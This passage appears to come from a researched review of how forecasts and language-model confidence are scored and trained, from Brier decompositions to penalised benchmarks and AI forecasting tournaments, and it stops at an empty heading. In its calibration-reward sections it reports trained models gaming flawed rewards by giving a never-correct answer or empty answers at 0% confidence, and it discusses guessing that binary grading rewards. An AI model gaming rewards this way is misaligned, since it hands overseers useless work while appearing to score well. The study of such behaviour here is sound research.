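The split works best when all the forecasts concern one kind of event, such as rain. Merkle and Hartman (2018) point out in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that it does not carry over easily to tournaments with mixed topics. Suppose half the questions concern a type of event that happens 50% of the time and half concern a type that happens 5% of the time. A forecaster who gives each question the base rate for its type gets a discrimination of 0.051, which is higher than Claude Opus scored on either set. A model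 can therefore appear to discriminate by recognizing the type of each question, even if it cannot tell which events within a type are more likely.

### Calibration error and the ROC curve

Most papers on language models report calibration and discrimination with separate measures. To compute expected calibration error (ECE), an evaluator sorts forecasts into bins, usually ten (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), and finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

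ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gives 41% to events that happen 49% of the time, and 49% to an equal number of events that happen 41% of the time. Ten bins put all these forecasts together, so the errors cancel and ECE is zero. Twenty bins separate them and give an ECE of 0.08. Very narrow bins can make ECE too high. If every forecast has its own bin, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 70% gets an ECE of 0.42, because each forecast is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1.

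Chance also adds to the error. Turtel and colleagues' test set has 965 questions. With that many forecasts spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically have an ECE of about 0.03. When Turtel and colleagues trained the same model three times, changing only the random seed, its ECE was 0.034, 0.031 and 0.063. Small differences in published ECE mean little unless the paper also gives a range of error.

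The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For each threshold, an evaluator calculates the share of events that happened whose forecasts were above it, and the same share for events that did not happen. The curve plots the first share against the second. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that did not, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means perfect ranking.

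Only the order of the forecasts affects AUC. The forecaster who stated 50% or 7% and the one who stated 65% or 2% both have an AUC of 0.76, and dividing all their probabilities by ten would not change it. AUC therefore can't be used to detect overconfidence, and a forecaster can be ignorant and still have a good ECE. The table compares the constant forecast with three versions of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on Turtel and colleagues' test set.

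| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 28.5% | 0.204 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Original model | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Model trained on the Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Model trained on the log score | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |

The constant forecast would score best if ECE were the only measure. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a paper on combining models' forecasts, likewise warns that a lower ECE does not necessarily mean a lower Brier score.

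### Bias, information and noise

Neither measure shows why a forecaster went wrong. In 2021 Ville Satopää, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues published a model that divides forecasting errors into bias, lack of information and noise. In the model, an event happens if a hidden quantity is high enough, and the forecaster sees only an imperfect signal of that quantity. Information is the part of the signal that varies with the hidden quantity, and noise is variation unrelated to it. Bias is a consistent shift that makes the forecasts too high or too low overall.

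Distinguishing noise from bias is useful because the remedies differ. Asking a model the same question several times and taking the median answer reduces noise but not bias. Turtel and colleagues asked the original GPT-OSS-120B each question five times. The individual forecasts scored 0.186 on average, while the medians scored 0.179.

The two trained versions have almost the same Brier score, but their estimated gains come from different sources. Training on the log score lowered the original model's Brier score by an estimated 6.1% through less bias, 2.6% through less noise and 1.3% through more information. Training on the Brier score lowered it by an estimated 5.8%, 0.4% and 3.7%, respectively. In both cases, more than half of the estimated gain came from correcting the overall level of the forecasts, which takes no knowledge of particular events. The estimates assume that the hidden quantity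 and the signal, which nobody can observe, follow normal distributions.

### Comparing forecasters on different questions

Raw Brier scores, where lower is better, are hard to compare across sets of questions. A forecaster who knows only the base rate scores 0.25 on events with a 50% chance and 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with equal numbers of each. A forecaster who predicts every 5% event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the 50% events scores 0.125 overall. One who knows only the base rate for the 5% events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% events gets a better overall score, about 0.099.

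The cleanest way to compare two forecasters is to average the difference between their Brier scores on the questions both answered. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.183 on the later questions and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.192, where lower is better. The error ranges of these averages overlap, so the averages alone don't establish which model did better. On shared questions, the average difference was 0.009, with a range from 0.001 to 0.017, which shows that the newer model did slightly worse. This comparison is more precise because a surprising outcome worsens both models' scores, so its effect mostly cancels out in the difference.

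When a question has many forecasters, Metaculus uses a peer score, which is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. A positive score means the forecaster did better than the others on average. If three people give 80%, 50% and 20% to an event that happens, their peer scores are +93, +22 and −115. The scores on a question always add up to zero. Forecasters can't change the part that comes from other people's forecasts, so honesty still gives them the best expected score. But the same forecast scores higher against weaker forecasters than against stronger ones.

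The benchmark ForecastBench faces a harder problem, because models join at different times and may share no questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe its difficulty-adjusted Brier score. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

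According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), the main leaderboard sets the difficulty of a prediction-market question to the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If a model gives 60% to an event that happens, its Brier score is 0.16. If the market gave the event 30%, the difficulty is 0.49, and the model's score is 0.33 below it. If the market gave it 90%, the difficulty is 0.01, and the model's score is 0.15 above it. Questions made from data series have no market price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty together with forecasters' skill.

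In simulations by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Dominus reports, rankings by the adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true order, compared with 0.81 for the peer score and 0.64 for the raw Brier score. But the adjustment makes an average forecaster look better on questions where the market scores poorly. This is because it subtracts the market's whole score, while Dominus found that when the market's score is 0.10 worse on one question than on another, the average forecaster's is only about 0.067 worse. And when two forecasters share no questions, as with GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters who took part in July 2024, Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison rests entirely on other models that link the two sets of questions.

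### Prizes for first place

A proper score encourages honesty if the forecaster wants the best expected score, but many contests reward only the winner. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters and one event. The first believes the chance is 80%, the second 90%. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. Reporting 95% instead would worsen her expected Brier score by 0.0225, but she would then win whenever the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

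Contest prizes can give forecasters a reason to distort their probabilities. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, built one model of the games and another of what his rivals would submit. He then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found the same incentive in Metaculus tournaments, because the money went to the top few places.

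Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest without randomness can make honesty strictly the best strategy. A fixed set of rivals and events allows only finitely many patterns of who wins under which outcomes, but a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, so some different reports must give the same chance of winning.

Their remedy is a lottery in which better forecasts buy better odds. With *n* forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

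1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others),

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score, so that higher is better. For the forecaster who believes 80%, honesty now gives a 50.5% chance of the prize and reporting 95% gives 49.4%. The log score won't work here because it has no limit, and the formula could produce a negative chance.

The lottery rewards honest forecasts, but it is bad at identifying the best forecaster. With *n* entrants, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so even a perfect forecaster among 100 entrants wins at most 2% of the time. When there are many independent events, Witkowski and colleagues instead hold a lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Small advantages add up across lotteries, so the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of events grows.

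The repeated lottery can need a very large number of events to identify the better forecaster. Suppose every event has an 80% chance, and one forecaster always says 80% while the other always says 90%. Ranking honest forecasters by Brier score would put the better one first with 95% confidence after about 170 events, while the repeated lottery would need about 27,000. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) reduces the number by requiring only approximate honesty. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) defines approximate honesty as a guarantee that a forecaster's best report stays within a set distance of what it believes.

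Since March 2024, Metaculus has used a simpler system that divides prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total peer score and pays nothing for negative totals. Squaring still rewards risk-taking, because a forecaster gains more from a high total than it loses from an equally low one. This matters less as the number of independent questions grows and luck evens out, and Metaculus calls the system "essentially proper" only when there are many such questions.

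Forecasting questions are often not independent, since one election can influence dozens of them. Paleka and colleagues show how this affects scores with the example of a hidden coin. If it lands heads, every event has a two-thirds chance of happening, and if tails, a one-third chance. An honest forecaster who can't see the coin says 50% each time and has an average log score of 0.69, where lower is better. A forecaster who bets on heads says two-thirds each time and averages 0.64 if the coin landed heads and 0.87 if it landed tails, while another bets on tails by saying one-third. The honest forecaster has the best expected score, but over many events one of the two gamblers will almost certainly beat it.

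This matters even if a model's overconfidence isn't a strategy for ranking first, because developers and users who pick the model at the top of a leaderboard may be picking one that happened to be overconfident in the right direction. It is unclear whether current models make such consistent bets. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own starting date, so that a single election can't decide the ranking in all of them.

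## Confidence in answers that can be checked at once

When the correct answers are already known, an evaluator can ask thousands of unrelated questions, so one lucky forecast has little effect on a model's average score. The forecast is now the model's confidence that its own answer is correct, and the same scoring rules apply. But the evaluator must first get that confidence from the model.

### Four ways to measure confidence

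The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to add an instruction to the prompt asking it to give a percentage along with its answer. This works with any model, but the percentage often doesn't indicate whether the answer is right. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Training can help. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes an early result from 2022, when Lin, Hilton and Evans taught GPT-3 to state percentages such as 61%.

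An evaluator can instead read the model's token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives "C" a probability of 80% in a multiple-choice question and chooses it, its confidence is 80%. For longer answers, the evaluator multiplies or averages the probabilities of the tokens. *Certainty robustness* (2026) recounts a 2022 variant in which Kadavath and colleagues asked a model whether its own answer was correct and read the probability of "yes". In sufficiently large models, this probability correlated with accuracy.

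Only people with access to a model's calculations can see its token probabilities. These probabilities also depend on wording, because a fact can be phrased in many ways, and each phrasing can have a low probability even if the model would never contradict the fact. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, usually commit to an answer in that working, so the final answer's tokens get a high probability even if the working was a guess. Calibration can also worsen during training. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI charts showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, but less so after reinforcement learning.

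A third method is to ask the same question many times and use the share of answers that agree. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for a birthday three times and got three different dates, the disagreement was a good sign that the model did not know. But agreement measures how consistent the answers are, and a model can be consistently wrong. When they asked the same model how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, so its most common answer had at least 50% agreement, although the correct number is 1. Repeated sampling also multiplies the compute needed, and somebody has to decide which answers count as the same. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes one approach, which groups the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary.

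Finally, a researcher can train a probe, a simple formula that converts the numbers a model computes internally while answering into a probability that the answer is right. Fitting it requires access to those numbers and a large set of answers already marked right or wrong. A version that takes more compute trains a second language model as a classifier, which reads the question and the answer and outputs a probability. Probes can pick up information that isn't reflected in the model's stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a 2026 finding by Miao and Ungar that a model's internal signal for being correct and its signal for the confidence it will state are both easy to read but unrelated.

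In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared most of these methods on one model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, to answer questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Its accuracy was then 63.0% on the HotpotQA test questions and 53.9% across six sets of other kinds of questions, including trivia, science and school mathematics. The table gives each method's calibration error (ECE, where 0 is best) and its discrimination (AUC, where 0.5 means none).

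| Source of the confidence | ECE, HotpotQA | AUC, HotpotQA | ECE, new tasks | AUC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a number | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Average token probability of the answer | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Second model as classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |

Nearly all the stated numbers were between 90% and 100%, and they did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all. The token probabilities were also far too high, but they ranked the answers better than any other method on HotpotQA. An evaluator with some marked answers could rescale them to correct the overall level without changing the ranking. The probe was fairly well calibrated on HotpotQA but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so it had learned little more than the model's average accuracy. Its calibration failed on the new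 tasks.

Other comparisons have reached different results. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists one study that found stated confidence better calibrated than sampled probabilities, another that found token probabilities better for less common questions, and a third that found agreement between answers better than stated confidence. It shows that the best method can change with the way researchers measure it, even when the answers are identical. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that chatbot users rely on what the model tells them and on behaviour such as refusing to answer, so good token probabilities don't help them if the stated confidence is wrong.

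### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace false answers to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from other facts. A model that has not learned the date can only produce a plausible one. The researchers proved a lower bound on how often this leads to false answers. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from this stage should give false birthdays at least about 20% of the time. The bound uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of a sample made up of things seen only once indicates how much the sample has missed.

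This proof covers models that are well calibrated in the sense of matching the text they learned from, so it does not show that false answers are inevitable. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never gives a false answer, and later training could in principle push a language model toward this behavior.

According to Kalai and colleagues, later training doesn't do this because developers want high scores on tests that discourage it. On a right-or-wrong test, any guess with some chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know". A search engine doesn't remove this incentive, because guessing still has a better expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

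Kalai and colleagues checked the main scoring method of ten widely used tests. Nine, including the programming test SWE-bench and the expert-level exam Humanity's Last Exam, mark each answer or task as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate answers from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a passable answer containing falsehoods. They conclude that adding a few special tests for false answers will achieve little while the main tests reward guessing.

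The incentive is real, but the paper reports no experiment training the same model under two grading schemes, so it does not show how many false answers would disappear if the tests changed.

### A price for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question. The rule is the one that *Reinforced Hesitation* uses for training (1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know"), with the penalty for a wrong answer set to *t*/(1 − *t*) points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns, on average,

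*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

Answering therefore raises the model's expected score only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, and 90% needs a penalty of 9. The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%. Indian engineering entrance exams also deduct marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT used to.

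Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on each of 40 questions, 60% on each of another 30 and 20% on each of the remaining 30. The table compares three policies for when to answer.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 62 | 38 | 0 | 62 | 24 | −52 |
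| Answer at 60% or above | 56 | 14 | 30 | 56 | 42 | 14 |
| Answer only at 95% | 38 | 2 | 60 | 38 | 36 | 32 |

Each policy scores best under one of the three penalties, although the model's knowledge is the same in each case. If a test's instructions leave out the penalty, its ranking partly reflects how well each developer guessed it. If the instructions give the threshold, one model can do best at every setting by adjusting how readily it answers.

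Kalai and colleagues call this adjustment behavioural calibration. An evaluator can test it without asking the model for percentages. The evaluator poses the same questions at several thresholds and checks that the share of right answers is at least as high as each threshold, such as 75% right when the threshold is 75%. A model could pass by answering only the easiest questions, so the evaluator also has to count its right answers. Prompts achieved little in *Honesty over Accuracy*, so announcing the threshold may not be enough to produce this behaviour.

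### Benchmarks that penalise errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a widely used benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software. A right answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and declining to answer leaves the score unchanged, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0.

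When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the best model in the paper, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* soon reported a score of 13 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, even though 88% of the time when the model did not give a right answer, it gave a wrong one. About a year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Easier questions can't explain the rise, because the newer version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Memorisation is also unlikely to explain it, because 86 models scored almost the same on the published questions as on the secret ones.

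Models can score well in very different ways, which the ranking does not show. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong and declined, or only partly answered, the remaining 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. If both models' answers stayed the same and the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point, Fable 5.1 would rank above Gemini 4 Carbon. With a penalty of 3 points, Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45.

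Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among responses that were not right. It is easy to misread because it does not show whether a model declined questions that it could have answered. A program that declined every question would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, ranked first by this measure on the *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, with a rate of 1%. Among the larger models of the later version, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but it was not among the top three by net score, so it can have answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

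Changes between two versions of a model are more informative. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy rose by 4 points. If the newer model had declined more questions at random, it would have lost right answers. It may have lost some anyway and made up for them with better knowledge, but the combined result is consistent with a model that is better at identifying the questions it would get wrong. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, by contrast, is no better than Mythos 5 at picking which questions to answer. Anthropic reports that it declines factual questions less often and gives both more right and more wrong answers, for a net score slightly below the older model's.

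These rates can't be compared with the ones that developers publish from their own tests. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's launch post for Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and then, within hours, 2%. The 2% and the 51% come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't show that either is wrong.

Penalties have also begun to appear in the general rankings that Kalai and colleagues wanted to change. In September 2026, AA-Omniscience was one of ten tests in Artificial Analysis' overall index of model ability. The index also included Humanity's Last Exam, which Kalai and colleagues list among the tests that give no credit for declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark by the company Harvey now gives no credit to work that contains a significant invented fact, even if it meets every other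 requirement. That rule discourages invention but doesn't specify how confident the model should be before including a doubtful point.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

A penalty with one threshold teaches a model only whether its confidence is above or below that line. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the idea to every threshold at once. Suppose a model states a confidence *q*, and a test with threshold *t* counts the response as an answer if *q* is at least *t* and as "I don't know" otherwise. To keep the numbers from growing without limit, let a right answer earn 2(1 − *t*) and a wrong answer cost 2*t*, which keeps the cost at *t*/(1 − *t*) times the gain. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer earns 2*q* − *q*² and a wrong answer earns −*q*². In both cases this equals

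correctness − (*q* − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score of the stated confidence.

Damani and colleagues use the same reward to train models. A right answer given with 100% confidence earns 1 point, and a wrong one loses 1. At 50% confidence, a right answer earns 0.75 and a wrong one loses 0.25.

The formula might seem to invite cheating. A model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence and get a perfect Brier score. Damani and colleagues proved that this never pays. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², so the expected reward is

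*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the model gets its highest expected score, *p*², by stating a confidence of *q* = *p*. Because *p*² grows with *p*, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. At the best stated confidence, a deliberately wrong answer scores 0, while an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right scores 0.25 on average.

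Some proper scores lack this property. With the log score, an honestly labelled answer earns an average of *p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

| Chance of being right | Expected reward, Brier score | Expected reward, log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Under the log score, an answer that is sure to be wrong scores better on average than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger bonus for being right fixes this only if the penalty is capped. For example, if the model may state only confidences between 1% and 99%, a bonus of about 4.6 points is enough to make the most likely answer score best again.

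Damani and colleagues built a small game to see whether models would exploit this. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also output −1, which was never correct, with 0% confidence. After training with the log score, the model chose −1 almost every time, and its accuracy and calibration error were both zero. After training with the Brier score, it made real predictions, got 34.4% of them right and had a calibration error of 0.02. This collapse under the log score did not occur on HotpotQA, where the model reached 59.5% accuracy with the log score and 62.1% with the Brier score. Whether a model learns to exploit a flawed reward therefore also depends on the task.

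The correctness bonus is essential even when the reward includes the Brier score. When the researchers rewarded an already trained model only for its Brier score, accuracy on HotpotQA fell to zero. The model output empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which maximizes that reward.

### What the training changed

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions included both paragraphs needed to answer them, a third included one and a third included neither, so some questions warranted more confidence than others. The model generated 32 responses to each question, each containing its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence level. A comparison model started from the same point, but its reward depended only on whether the answer was right.

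The model trained on correctness alone got 63.0% of the HotpotQA test questions right, and the model trained on both terms got 62.1%. With the added term, calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.03. AUC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so the model also learned to give its right answers somewhat higher confidence than its wrong ones. Its calibration error was slightly lower than the separate classifier's 0.07, but repeated runs of the same training can differ by that much, as Turtel and colleagues found with their forecasting model.

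Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other open models, OLMo-2-7B from the Allen Institute for AI and Alibaba's newer Qwen3-8B. Each pair of numbers in the table below gives the result of training on correctness alone, then the result with the confidence term. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the Brier score that the model trained with the confidence term would have got if it had stated its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

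| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0%, 62.1% | 0.37, 0.03 | 0.37, 0.21 | 0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 61.7%, 61.3% | 0.38, 0.09 | 0.38, 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 62.7%, 61.8% | 0.36, 0.23 | 0.36, 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, new tasks | 53.9%, 56.2% | 0.46, 0.21 | 0.46, 0.21 | 0.25 |
| OLMo-2-7B, new tasks | 50.8%, 49.3% | 0.48, 0.20 | 0.48, 0.22 | 0.25 |
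| Qwen3-8B, new tasks | 65.5%, 65.6% | 0.29, 0.17 | 0.28, 0.17 | 0.23 |

On HotpotQA, hedging could have produced most of the improvement. Qwen2.5-7B's Brier score fell by 0.16, but a model that always stated 62% confidence would have achieved about five-sixths of that drop. OLMo-2 did no better than a constant confidence would have, and Qwen3 did worse. The theorem guarantees that honest confidence earns the highest reward, but not that training will produce it.

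However, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidences covered the whole range, with many between 40% and 80%, so it was not just repeating one number. It is also very unlikely to have memorised 62%, because two-thirds of its training questions lacked some of the evidence, while the test questions had all of it.

On the new tasks, all three models beat the constant, though none had trained on those kinds of questions. Part of this advantage may come from recognising that one set of questions is harder than another, which requires less self-knowledge than spotting a particular wrong answer. Calibration errors on these tasks were still large, at around 0.2. A model that is 20 points too confident on average would, for example, state 80% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time.

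Averaging over several tasks can also make a bad method look good. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, every version of Qwen2.5-7B got roughly 90% right. The version trained on correctness alone stated 85% to 100% confidence in every answer, so it appeared well calibrated here by coincidence. On the other new tasks, the answers it gave with 80% to 90% confidence were right only about 30% of the time.

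Training on mathematics gave weaker results on other subjects. In mathematics, adding the confidence term lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and barely changed accuracy (72.7% with the term, 72.9% without). On other subjects, it lowered the calibration error from 0.49 to 0.25, but also lowered accuracy from 52.5% to 50.9%. A version that was first trained on 500 worked examples of doubting one's own solution had the best calibration and the worst accuracy on other subjects, 43.8%. It often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one sentence to the prompt raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

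Adding the confidence term to the reward improved calibration more than having the model analyse its doubts in writing. When the model rewarded only for correctness was asked to analyse its doubts before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence term had an error of 0.09 even when the prompt told it to skip the analysis.

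Later papers, including *RL-ARC* (2026) and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), build on this reward. *RL-ARC* also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning. Adoption by other researchers is a good sign, but it is not a replication. The models in the original experiments had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models that most people use.

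### Better answers, or better labels?

In these experiments the confidence term did not reliably improve single answers. Accuracy fell by up to a point on HotpotQA, and on new tasks it rose for one model, fell for another and barely changed for the third. One possible reason for the small losses is that the combined reward gives a model less for improving on its hardest questions than a reward for correctness alone. Raising an answer's chance of being right from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the expected reward under correctness alone, but only 0.03 when the expected reward is *p*². Under *p*², raising that chance from 80% to 90% adds 0.17.

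Confidence can still improve answers indirectly. Damani and colleagues had the trained model answer each question several times, then chose the final answer by vote. Weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence gave higher accuracy than counting the votes equally. This would not work if stated confidence were unrelated to whether an answer was correct.

However, the model's confidences in competing answers to the same question were not always consistent. They added up to about 100% on HotpotQA but often to more than that on new tasks, though the excess was smaller than for the model trained on correctness alone.

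This reward does not encourage the model to decline too often, because declining never improves its score. "I don't know" with 0% confidence scores nothing, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right, labelled as 10%, scores 0.01 on average. The model therefore keeps guessing and states its honest confidence in each guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that this can sound odd in conversation, since a model asked for a birthday it doesn't know would have to name a date and add that it is 1/365 certain. They would prefer the model to say that it does not know.

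Rewarding a model for declining carries the opposite risk. Damani and colleagues also trained a model that got 1 point for a right answer, half a point for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. They suggest that such a model may stop attempting difficult questions during training and so never learn to solve them. Their results don't settle this, because although the model matched the others' accuracy on HotpotQA, at 62.1%, they tested it with instructions never to decline. Not rewarding abstention at all is also risky. Training models to reason often made them worse at declining questions they should not answer, according to results from AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark that Damani and colleagues cite.

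An accurate confidence label prevents a mistake only if somebody acts on it. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* notes that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it outputs. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* proposes withholding every answer whose confidence is below a threshold and showing "I don't know" instead. The user could then choose a high threshold for medical questions and a low one for a pub quiz. But a threshold is less reliable when the model is poorly calibrated. Damani and colleagues' models remained overconfident on unfamiliar tasks, so a 75% threshold there could let through answers that are right much less than 75% of the time.

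## Forecasting tournaments with AI entrants

Forecasting tournaments use questions about the near future, so no model can have memorised the outcomes. Entrants submit probabilities by a deadline, and the organisers score them as the outcomes become known. Two tournaments compare AI systems with skilled people. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench uses superforecasters, people selected for a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Metaculus' FutureEval uses ten paid professionals, whom the site calls Pros.

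### How ForecastBench works

For *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a program that updates a bank of several thousand questions every night. Half of the questions in each set are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The other half are dataset questions, which the program writes by filling in a template from a data series. One such question is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% from this month's figure.

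Every two weeks the program draws a new set of questions and fixes it ten days before the forecasts are due. AI teams receive it 24 hours before the deadline, which leaves them little time to game the test. Entrants give one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, for dates between a week and ten years away. The long-range forecasts will take years to score, so the leaderboard currently reflects mostly short-range ones. A new entrant appears on the main leaderboard after 50 days, once enough of its questions have resolved. Its overall score is the plain average of its market and dataset scores, both adjusted for question difficulty.

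The human baseline dates from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered a subset of 200 questions. Their median forecast was more accurate than the best model's (p < 0.001; chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times). The leading models of the time, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were about as accurate as the median forecast from a group of ordinary people.

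### How FutureEval works

FutureEval's questions are written for the tournament or adapted from the main site, and the Pros answer some of the bots' questions in the same season. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, and the Pros answered 99 of those questions. One question was whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. When the series began in 2024, Metaculus also counted only the forecasts that stood when it published its crowd forecast, so that neither the bots nor the Pros could copy the crowd.

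Metaculus forms a bot team by ranking the bots on the questions that the Pros did not answer and taking the top ten. For a yes-or-no question, the bot team and the Pro team each use the median of their members' forecasts. The match between the teams uses different questions from the ranking, so a bot that made the team through luck gets no advantage from that luck in the match.

The result is a head-to-head score, a peer score with only two participants. A negative score means the bots did worse. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that when the Pros gave 50% to the actual outcome, the bots typically gave it about 41%. At −1.25, the bots would have given it 49.4%.

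### What a leading bot does

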